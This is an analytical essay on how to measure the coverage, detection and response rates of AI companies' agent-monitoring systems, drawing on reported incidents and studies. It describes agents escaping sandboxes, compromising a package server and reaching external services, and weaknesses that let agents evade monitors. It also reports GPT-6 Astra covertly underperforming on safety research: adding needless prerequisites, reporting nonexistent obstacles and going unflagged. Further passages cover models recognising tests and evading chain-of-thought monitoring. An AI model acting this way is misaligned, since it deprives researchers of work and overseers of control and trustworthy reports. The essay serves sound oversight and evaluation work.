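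Response was also a problem. In May, agents had used Artifactory, the internal server for software packages, to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect. In early July they compromised the server and caused an outage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. Somebody presumably noticed the outage, but an outage can look like an ordinary fault, and staff can repair a server without finding out why an agent was interfering with it. People familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that evaluations run so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

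### What the replay of the incident tested

In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. According to The Tribune, the company believes the alert would have given responders "time to interrupt the activity well before" the models could reach external services.

That statement covers the whole chain, but the replay tested only part of it. Engineers fed the recording to the monitors, so scope coverage was 100% by design. In July the logs never reached the monitors, and a replay can't show whether logs from the next unusual workload will reach them. The replay also didn't require anyone to respond. The 30 hours of warning come from the recording, but the claim that someone would have used them rests on a judgement about staff, shifts and paging rules.

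A company's own hindsight test is still worth running. It would have been alarming if the new system had missed an incident that its engineers knew in detail. The company can also use the lead time to estimate how quickly people would need to act in a similar incident.

The result would be more convincing if the company also reported the number of false alarms, because a monitor that paged someone about every evaluation would also have raised the alarm within 30 minutes of the escape. The company could run the same monitor, with the same settings, over a few hundred ordinary cybersecurity evaluations and publish how often it alerts. It could also finalize the monitor's configuration before letting outsiders choose the incident, preferably one from another company that the engineers haven't studied.

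### How much agent traffic the monitors could cover

The best outside estimate of scope coverage comes from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. Each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their pilot exercise, which aimed to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and to assess whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. Rein and Kaufman had access to the company's code, the monitors' prompts and configuration, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

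METR estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents whose models match or exceed GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found several weaknesses that could have let an agent avoid the monitoring or switch it off.

Suppose the monitor detects 95% of the misbehaviour that reaches it. This figure is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published its rates. If incidents are equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, the share that the monitor flags is:

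```
with 75% of traffic eligible:   0.75 × 0.95 = 71%
with 94% of traffic eligible:   0.94 × 0.95 = 89%
```

If the monitor covers between 75% and 94% of traffic, a 95% detection rate falls to between 71% and 89% overall, before accounting for how people respond to alerts. At 75% coverage, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds three percentage points to the overall rate, while extending the same monitor to 94% of traffic adds 18.

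Incidents may well not be equally common. Suppose the monitors cover a share *s* of the traffic, and an incident is *k* times as likely in the rest. The share of incidents that reaches a monitor is then:

share of incidents reaching the monitor = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

Multiplying by the assumed 95% gives the share flagged:

| How common incidents are in uncovered traffic | 75% eligible | 94% eligible |
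|---|---:|---:|
| One tenth as common as in covered traffic | 92% | 94% |
| Equally common | 71% | 89% |
| Ten times as common | 22% | 58% |

The most favourable row would be realistic if the company left out only routine work, such as agents that reformat documents. The July incident, however, started in a workload where OpenAI had turned off safeguards, set its strongest models to attack software and left the misalignment monitors off. One incident is not enough to determine whether *k* is 3 or 30, but it suggests that the equal spread is optimistic for that period.

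Traffic that is eligible for monitoring may also go unmonitored. Diario TI reports from the same exercise that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, so the configuration files alone can't show what a monitor reads. Simply taking another 10% off the sums above would be wrong, because this figure covers only one product and may overlap with the other estimate.

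The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR first announced that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. The evaluators had not verified the fixes. Their estimate describes the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion that followed, so it does not measure OpenAI's present scope coverage. Even with the source code, the two evaluators could not narrow their range below 19 percentage points, so someone who only reads a company's announcements is unlikely to do better.

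### When somebody has to answer the alert

In September 2026, every step worked when a model at OpenAI escaped through DNS queries. Business Today reports that monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment.

This is better evidence than the July replay because nobody at OpenAI knew beforehand what the model would do, and a real person had to respond. But the 18 minutes cover only the time until that person started reading. The important figure for response coverage is the time until somebody stops the agent, which can be much longer if the evidence is confusing or the person on duty lacks the authority to halt an expensive run.

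The case also came from frontier training, the only workload that can page a responder at any hour, according to Diario TI. Alerts from the other workloads reach people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began around Sunday, 20 September. If the escape happened that day, the same event in most other workloads would have paged nobody until Monday.

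These limits exist because of false alarms. Suppose a workload produces 30,000 transcripts a day, and the monitoring system wrongly pages the responder for one in 10,000. Even this very low rate produces three false pages a day, one of them on average during the eight hours when the responder is asleep. If the workload has one real incident a month, the responder gets about 90 false pages for each real one. Few people would keep getting up at night for that, and a sensible manager would switch off the night-time pages before the responder began ignoring them.

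This connects the detection rate to response coverage. Engineers can catch more misbehaviour by lowering the threshold for an alert, but the extra false alarms may force the company to restrict paging. Take two invented settings for a monitor, and an incident that does its damage within an hour:

- With a high threshold, the monitor detects 80% of such incidents. False alarms are rare enough for paging day and night, and responders act in time on 90% of correct flags. Together that gives 72%.
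- With a low threshold, it detects 95%, but the company pages people only during a 40-hour working week. Forty hours are 24% of a week. Even if responders never miss an alert in those hours, the company acts in time on 23% of incidents.

An offline suite would rank the low threshold first.

The faster harm arrives, the more a restriction on paging matters. An alert sent at six on Friday evening and not seen until nine on Monday morning waits 63 hours. The July agents took a little over 30 hours to get from the sandbox escape to the breach. Under working-hours paging, a warning issued within half an hour would still have come too late if it arrived at the start of a weekend. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, so that stopping it would not depend on somebody being awake. Unanswered false alarms would also halt work,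 so the safeguard still needs a low false alarm rate.

The working-hours rule also shows why progress in one part of the chain may not improve the human response at the end. OpenAI's monitors now cover all internal Codex traffic, which is a real improvement. When paging is off, the monitors can still collect evidence and help staff find patterns, but they give little protection against an agent that does something harmful at ten in the evening.

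### Marker events

An end-to-end test covers every step from the agents' work to the company's response. The simplest version sends a harmless marker through every workload and checks whether it reaches the monitor. The EICAR test file serves a similar purpose for antivirus software. It is a short, harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed their products will detect as if it were a virus, so anyone can use it to check that their antivirus software is switched on.

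For agents, the marker could be a line of text containing a random number, which an agent prints as part of an otherwise ordinary task. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every workload in which agents run.
2. Send a marker with its own number through each of them, and record the time.
3. At the monitor, record which numbers arrive and when.
4. Look for the missing numbers and find out where the logs stopped.
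5. Repeat this every day, because a change of configuration can disconnect a workload overnight.

If a company has 400 workloads and markers arrive from 372 of them, 93% of its workloads are connected. Scope coverage is the share of agent activity that comes from connected workloads, so if the other 28 account for a fifth of all activity, scope coverage is 80%. Arrival times matter too. If a marker takes six hours to reach the monitor, changing the monitor's prompt won't fix the delay.

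The weak point is the list in step 1, because a company that leaves its evaluations out of its monitoring can just as easily leave them out of the marker test. A marker sent through ExploitGym in June would not have arrived, and the next day's results would have shown the gap, but only if ExploitGym had been on the list. The list should therefore come from records that the company keeps for another purpose, such as those showing which jobs are using its hardware. Every agent uses processors that somebody pays for, so these records are a better starting point than the monitoring team's own list.

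A marker shows that a connection works. The monitor needs no judgement to find a random number, so a perfect result gives no evidence about its detection rate. A company can send a similar marker through the paging system to check that the right telephone rings, but the person who answers will know at once that nothing is wrong.

### Planted cases in live review

A company can test reviewers' judgement under ordinary conditions by planting cases in the real stream of work without telling them. The red team arranges for an agent to misbehave harmlessly in a contained copy of a real workload. The agent's transcript goes through the same logs as everything else, and if the monitor flags it, the alert goes to whoever is on duty.

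Test cases inserted into live monitoring need more preparation than those in an offline suite. A transcript that a language model made up would fail at OpenAI's Layer 3, which compares the transcript with network logs and system telemetry. The investigator would find that the connection in the transcript never took place and would rightly dismiss the case. Live insertion therefore works best with simulated attacks, which leave real traces in those records.

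The point where the red team inserts a case also affects what the test measures. If a case goes in at the start of the chain, the company tests the whole chain, but the responders see only the cases that the monitor flags. With 20 planted cases and a 50% detection rate, the responders would get ten, too few to show much about their performance. To test them separately, the red team can add more cases directly to the queue of flagged transcripts.

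A company also has to decide what "in time" means before it scores anything. Suppose responders receive 20 planted alerts. They contain 12 within an hour, deal with another five the next morning and wrongly close the remaining three. Response coverage is 60% with a one-hour deadline and 85% with a one-day deadline. The one-day figure might suit an agent that is slowly copying files to a place it shouldn't use, and the one-hour figure an agent that is deleting them. (With only 20 cases, either percentage has a wide margin of error.)

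### What airports learned from doing both

Airport security has used unannounced tests for decades. In threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. An officer who notices it presses a button, and the software then reveals that the threat was artificial so the officer can check the real bag. If the officer misses it, a message appears. The airport can then measure each officer's detection rate under real working conditions, including at the end of a long shift.

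The method tests only one step, however, because the threat exists only on the screen. Covert tests can also show whether the metal detector works and whether officers search a suspicious passenger properly. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoint officers in 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. In one test the detector worked and an alarm went off, but the officer who then patted the investigator down failed to find the fake explosive taped to his back.

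American airports already had threat image projection at the time, and the Transportation Security Administration counted 2,653 firearms that officers found in carry-on bags during 2015. Checkpoints still failed 96% of the tests. That figure is not a reliable estimate of an ordinary smuggler's chance of getting through, because the full results were classified and the testers knew the procedures well enough to target the gaps. But the tests showed that the parts did not work together as a checkpoint, which testing any single part could not have shown.

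Reviewers miss threats partly because they rarely see a real one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner, before they would have found the target.

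Other psychologists disputed the explanation. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were slips of the finger by people who had fallen into a rhythm, and found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. In further experiments published that year, Wolfe's group still found more misses with rare targets after allowing corrections. The size of the effect therefore depends on the task, and the 30% is not a reliable estimate for people who read agent transcripts, since they spend minutes on each one and can reopen a case. The basic worry still applies, because a responder who has closed 60 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

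The effect is a problem for people more than for AI monitors, because a model that reads each transcript with no memory of the previous ones doesn't get used to false alarms. It matters at the end of the chain, where a person decides whether to halt the work.

Planted cases can reduce the effect as well as measure it. If a monitor flags 2,000 transcripts in a month and 50 of them show real misbehaviour, one flag in 40 is real. If the red team adds 200 planted cases to the queue, 250 of 2,200 flags deserve action, or about one in nine. The responders read 10% more and have a better reason to stay alert. But their score on the planted cases measures how well they work while those cases are in the queue, and they will probably do worse if the company drops the programme to save money. Ten minutes of practice cases at the start of a shift may keep some of the benefit at lower cost. Wolfe's group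 found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped volunteers during longer stretches when targets were rare.

### What live tests cost

Ten planted cases a month, each occupying two responders for 45 minutes, take 15 hours of staff time. A large AI company can spare that during the day. A night test also wakes somebody up and adds to the unnecessary pages that led the company to restrict paging. But a company that tests only in the daytime won't learn how well its responders handle alerts at night, so a few night tests a year are probably worth the annoyance.

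Confusing tests with real incidents is more dangerous. Responders may close a real alert because they assume it is a test. They may also take a planted case for a real incident and halt a training run or call in another company's security staff. Each test therefore needs a controller who is on duty throughout, holds a list of the planted cases and can step in before either mistake does harm. Responders should treat every alert as real until the controller tells them otherwise. Neither they nor the agents should be able to see the list, since an agent with access could present its own misbehaviour as a test.

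Reviewers also learn to spot the tests. Airport officers can come to recognise the gun images if the software's library is small, and agent reviewers may notice that planted cases all come from the same server or always arrive on a Tuesday. Measured response coverage then rises without any improvement in the response to real incidents. A company can check for this by asking reviewers, after they close a case, to guess whether it was planted. If half the cases are planted and reviewers guess right about half the time, the planted cases are well disguised. If they guess right in 18 cases out of 20, the coverage figure mostly reflects how well they recognise the red team's tests.

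## How much a detection rate proves

The monitor described earlier flagged 166 of 200 planted cases, or 83%. If the same red team wrote another 200 cases in the same way, the unchanged monitor might catch 160 or 172 of them. The 83% is therefore an estimate, and engineers need to know how far off it could be.

### Sampling error and perfect scores

For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, each either caught or missed, the usual approximation is:

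```
95% confidence interval  =  p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )
```

With 166 catches in 200 cases, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 88%. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the monitor's true detection rate on cases of that kind. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The rates for single catalogue entries are much less certain. A monitor that catches 8 of 20 sandbox escapes scores 40%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. (That range comes from an exact calculation, because the approximation is poor for small samples.) If the monitor also catches 10 of 20 data leaks, engineers can't reliably say which of the two it handles worse.

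Comparing two versions of a monitor takes fewer cases, because both versions read the same transcripts and only their disagreements matter. Suppose a new version catches 172 of the 200 instead of 166, catching eight cases the old version missed and missing two it caught. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and ten disagreements would split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be real but could easily be luck.

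The approximation fails completely for a perfect score. With *p* = 1 the margin is zero, which would mean certainty after 20 tests. For this situation there is the rule of three. If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives:

```
(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05     →     m ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

If a monitor catches every one of *n* independent cases, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on such cases is below about 3/*n*. For 400 cases the bound is 0.75%. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised the rule among doctors in 1983, in a paper on how to interpret studies in which no patient had a complication.

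### Twenty variants of one scenario

Few test suites contain 3,000 independent cases, or even 400. A red team usually writes a scenario and then produces variants by changing the file names, the server or the user's wording. A monitor that handles one variant of the deleted-folder scenario will probably handle most of the others, and one that fails on a variant may fail on them all.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview 20 people in one village instead of 20 people across a country. They correct for it with the design effect:

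```
design effect           =  1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size   =  number of tests ÷ design effect
```

Here *m* is the number of variants in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. At ρ = 0 the variants behave like separate tests, and at ρ = 1 the monitor gets a whole family either right or wrong.

Suppose a test set has 20 families of 20 variants, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 400 tests provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. If the monitor catches all 400, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 8%, instead of the 0.75% that 400 independent tests would give.

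| Correlation within a family | Effective number of tests | Bound on the miss rate after 400 catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 138 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 8% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

Engineers can't estimate the correlation from a monitor that catches everything, because there are no misses that could cluster. They can estimate it from an earlier version that missed some attacks. If its 40 misses were spread thinly over all 20 families, the correlation is close to zero, and if they all came from two families, it is close to 1.

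Adding families helps much more than adding variants. With the same correlation of 0.5, 400 tests in 100 families of four give as much information as 160 independent tests, and the bound drops to 1.9%. But somebody has to think of the 80 extra scenarios, while a language model can easily generate variants, which is probably why test suites tend to grow by adding variants. Running every case five times shows how consistent the monitor is, but it doesn't add scenarios.

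The same correction applies to imperfect scores. If the 200 cases behind the 83% came from ten families of 20, again with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error grows from 5 points to 17. The monitor's true rate could then be anywhere from 66% to almost 100%.

### When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false

These intervals cover only the monitor's misses. False alarms need a separate calculation.

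If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, then 100 in a million do. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 95 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct.

For any base rate *b* (the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour), detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*:

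```
share of flags that are real  =  (b × d) ÷ ( b × d + (1 − b) × f )
```

Improving the detection rate to 100% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 0.9% to only 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

Companies seldom publish base rates, but OpenAI has released two. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than researchers had asked and didn't tell them, which OpenAI calls covert underperformance. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures from OpenAI's internal Codex records. Astra's chain of thought included a decision to help less without disclosing it in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of requests for ordinary research on AI capabilities.

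With the monitor from the example, about 19% of flags would be real at the higher base rate and 9% at the lower one. Both base rates probably understate covert underperformance, because they include only the cases where Astra wrote the decision down. But they are far too high to use as estimates for something like a sandbox escape.

If the base rate is zero, every flag is false however good the monitor is. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came close to this when they tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share as sabotage. People who read flagged transcripts judged them all to be false alarms. The team also found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

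A second reviewer can make a monitor with many false alarms usable. Suppose the reviewer keeps 95% of the real flags and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 90 real flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half deserve a person's attention, and the overall detection rate falls only from 95% to 90%. This is the argument for OpenAI's layers, and it explains why the company can tolerate false alarms from its activation probes. The calculation holds only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. A harmless transcript that confused the first reviewer is probably confusing, so the second may well misjudge it too.

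### Choosing the threshold

Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, and engineers choose the score at which the monitor raises an alert. The figures here are invented, for a company with a million transcripts a month, 100 of which contain misbehaviour:

| Alert at a score of | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags a month | Share of flags that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
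| 90 | 60% | 0.01% | 160 | 38% |
| 70 | 83% | 0.2% | 2,083 | 4% |
| 40 | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

All four rows describe the same monitor. A company could raise its published detection rate from 83% to 95% by changing one setting, without making the monitor any better at telling misbehaviour from ordinary work. A program that flags 95% of all transcripts at random also has a 95% detection rate, so a detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

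A fair comparison of two monitors uses the same false alarm rate for both. If monitor A detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate, and monitor B detects 80% with a 0.1% false alarm rate, it isn't clear which is better. Engineers have to raise A's threshold until its false alarm rate is also 0.1%. A might then detect 85% of attacks, or only 60%.

By the rule of three, showing that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 independent harmless transcripts without a single flag. No red team will write that many, but real traffic supplies them, since nearly all of it is harmless. Someone still has to read the transcripts the monitor flags to separate false alarms from real detections. Engineers should also choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the rates on another, because the threshold that performs best on any one set does so partly by luck.

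Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Lowering it from 70 to 40 in the table catches 12 more cases a month and adds about 8,000 false alarms, or 667 for each extra catch. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, that is about 111 hours of reading per catch. The lower threshold is worth it if a missed case costs the company 1,000 hours of repair work, and a waste if it costs 50. (It also assumes that people read the ten-thousandth flag as carefully as the first, which they won't.)

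### Mills's planted bugs

These calculations all assume that the planted cases are a random sample of the misbehaviour the company worries about. Nobody has ever drawn such a sample, and the red team wrote these cases itself. What the detection rate proves therefore also depends on how closely the cases resemble what agents do when nobody has asked them to misbehave.

Software engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed estimating the number of bugs in a program by adding some on purpose, a method known as error seeding. Testers then look for bugs without knowing which ones were planted. If they find 80 of 100 planted bugs, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. So if they also found 20 real bugs, the program started with about 25, and about five remain.

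```
real bugs in total  ≈  real bugs found × planted bugs ÷ planted bugs found
```

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark some, release them and count how many in the next catch have marks.

A company can do this sum with its monitor. If the monitor catches 83% of planted cases and has found 50 real ones in a month, there were about 60 in total and it missed about ten. But the sum assumes that real misbehaviour is exactly as easy to catch as planted misbehaviour. If the monitor in fact catches only half of the real cases, there were 100 and it missed 50. (It's harder still to estimate how many *kinds* of misbehaviour nobody has discovered.)

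Software researchers have checked how well artificial bugs stand in for real ones. For the 2014 paper *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, René Just and five colleagues collected 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They also generated artificial faults, called mutants, by making small automatic edits such as swapping a plus for a minus.

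For each real fault, Just and colleagues compared a test suite that exposed it with one that didn't. In 73% of cases, the suite that exposed the fault also caught more mutants. Suites that did well on mutants tended to do well on real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code each suite ran. They thought better mutants could represent some of the remaining 27%, but that mutants could not represent 17% of all the real faults, for example because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm.

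The artificial faults were useful, but a test suite that caught all of them could still have missed a sizeable share of real bugs. There is no reason to expect the same 73% for agents. Mutants resemble many real bugs because both are small mistakes in a line of code, but a red team's invented scenario of a misbehaving agent need not resemble what a trained model does by itself.

A company can also get some evidence without planting anything, by reading a random sample of what the monitor let through. OpenAI passes 5% of the activity its probes don't flag to the next layer of monitoring, and this sample could serve that purpose. If the next layer finds three real cases in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in all unflagged activity, though the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 12 to 175, because the count is so small. The estimate also leaves out anything the next layer fails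 to recognise. Having people read part of the sample would help with that, but it would take staff time.

### A natural case that the monitors did not flag

Researchers could test resemblance directly by running one monitor on staged and natural examples of the same misbehaviour and comparing the detection rates. Astra's covert underperformance comes fairly close to showing what such a test might find, though it wasn't set up as one.

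Researchers at OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August 2026 because their work wasn't getting done. Astra was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety and alignment tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. IT之家 reports that one researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that in most of the affected sessions "our misalignment monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment".

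OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same under both.

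The next step matters most for anyone who writes planted cases. OpenAI removed groups of transcripts one after another and measured the gap again, as IT之家 describes:

| Transcripts left in | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---:|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated intentions to hide reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without even brief ethical doubts | 0.75 points |

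A red team asked to stage "the agent quietly holds back" would naturally write a transcript in which the agent decides to hold back. Judging by the third row, transcripts like that account for little of the real effect. A monitor could catch all the staged ones, have a detection rate near 100% for that catalogue entry, and still miss most of what Astra was doing.

Looking for ethical doubts in the chain of thought, the fix that the last row suggests, would presumably flag many records in which Astra went on to do the work properly. Such doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning records from safety research, or about one in 13.

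OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Perhaps nobody had also told the monitors to look for this behaviour, in which case the fault was in the catalogue rather than the detection. OpenAI says it is developing new evaluations and monitoring for covert underperformance.

### Agents that recognise a test

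Planted cases can also differ from real ones because the agent notices that the situation is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI warned in its December post that by adapting to what it thinks the evaluator wants, a model can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is in real use.

A change in how often the agent misbehaves does little harm to a monitor test by itself. The detection rate covers only the runs in which the agent misbehaved, so the red team can run more attempts if misbehavior is rarer in the staged environment. A change in how the agent misbehaves is a bigger problem. An agent that suspects a test may misbehave more clumsily or more carefully than usual, or write about the test in its chain of thought, and the monitor is then tested on transcripts unlike those from real work.

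Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure how realistic their staged environment was. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the tool results for the model under test. Petri's simulations were often unconvincing, with oddly convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team studied the requests the real Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes and built a closer imitation of it.

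To test how well the simulation imitated real use, they used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised the tasks in those records, and they ran the same tasks through the simulation. This gave them real and simulated transcripts of similar work, so any remaining difference came from the environment, not the task. They then showed a model one transcript of each type and asked it which was the evaluation.

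On ordinary tasks, the three Claude models could hardly tell tests from real work. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. When a test offered an opportunity for sabotage, however, the models could still tell it from real work, and they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. More realistic tool results won't remove that clue, because a test of dangerous behaviour has to make such behaviour possible.

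The team also counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the team couldn't read its chain of thought, so that result isn't reassuring. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

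All four models are now at least a year old, and the problem is growing. OpenAI found that "metagaming", its word for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, increased during capabilities training in o3 and later models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The 62% is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would score on the same transcripts.

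A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes it hard to judge whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acts. The share of tests in which it withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results, so some of that drop may not carry over to real work.

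### Misbehaving more under test

In a study published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised Codex records. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they know somebody is watching.

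Depending on the model, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for the attack.

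Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This helps in ranking models, but the scores were off by up to 37 points.

If a red team used the failed runs from this test as planted cases, many would show the agent ignoring a warning while explaining that it had spotted a trick. Real agents that ignore warnings probably have other reasons, such as being in a hurry to finish, and few of the planted cases would test the monitor on those.

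Engineers can check for this by scoring transcripts in which the agent mentions a test separately from the rest. Suppose the agent mentions a test in 80 of the 200 planted cases, and the monitor flags 76 of those 80 but only 90 of the other 120. The overall detection rate is still 83%, but it is 95% when the agent mentions a test and 75% when it doesn't. If agents mention tests in only a tenth of real misbehaviour, the expected rate in real use is about 77%. The planted cases could also understate the real rate, since a monitor may classify an escape attempt as harmless because the agent called it a test.

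### A prompt tuned for one of three models

When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Terra and Luna as monitors, it used a prompt optimised for Sol, as Diario TI reports. A small invented example, with all detection rates measured at the same false alarm rate, shows how much difference it could make:

| | Prompt tuned for Sol | Prompt tuned for Terra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sol | 90% | 84% |
| Terra | 80% | 88% |

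Sol leads by ten points in the first column but by only two when each model uses its own prompt, so the cheaper model might be the better buy.

The first column is still the right one for a company that has settled on that prompt and only needs to choose a model to use with it. Its scores depend on both the model and the prompt, so they can't show which model is the better monitor in general. Tuning can also inflate Sol's score if engineers adjusted the prompt on the same cases they later used for the comparison.

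### What the 83% allows a company to claim

A careful engineer could defend a statement like this: "Version 12 of the monitor flagged 83% of 200 planted cases from 100 scenario families, written by people who had not tuned it. Its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic was 0.2%. We expect a similar detection rate on new cases written in the same way." The confidence interval around the 83% accounts for chance variation in which cases the red team wrote. It doesn't account for the possibility that the whole red team might be wrong about what misbehaviour looks like. Writing 2,000 cases instead of 200 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct that mistake.

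"Our monitor detects 83% of misbehaviour" is a different claim, and the evidence for it has to come from outside the suite.

Red teams can reasonably reply that they make their cases difficult, with an agent that hides what it did, while most real misbehaviour is clumsy and open. If so, the 83% understates how well the monitor does in practice. Engineers in other fields often reason this way, for instance when they test a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it.

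The reply is right as long as difficulty lies on a single scale. A heavier load is always harder on a bridge, but a transcript can be difficult in many unrelated ways. Astra's underperformance differed in kind from the cases a red team would write. In most sessions there was no visible decision to hide anything, so a monitor trained to detect elaborate cover stories would have had none to detect.

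Whether the detection rate on difficult planted cases is a cautious estimate of the real rate depends partly on how much real misbehaviour takes a form that the test suite doesn't contain. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of difficult planted cases, 95% of clumsy real ones and 5% of real ones in an unfamiliar form. If a tenth of real misbehaviour takes the unfamiliar form, the monitor catches 86% overall, so 70% is a cautious estimate. If the unfamiliar share exceeds about 28%, the true rate falls below 70% and the estimate is too optimistic. The estimate can also mislead at a much lower share if the unfamiliar cases do the most damage.

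A change of agent can also change whether a suite is harder or easier than the real cases. The GPT-6.2 system card, as thezvi quotes it, says the new Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than the old one in some tests. Planted cases that were harder to detect than anything GPT-6 Astra did may be about as hard as what its successor does, or easier.

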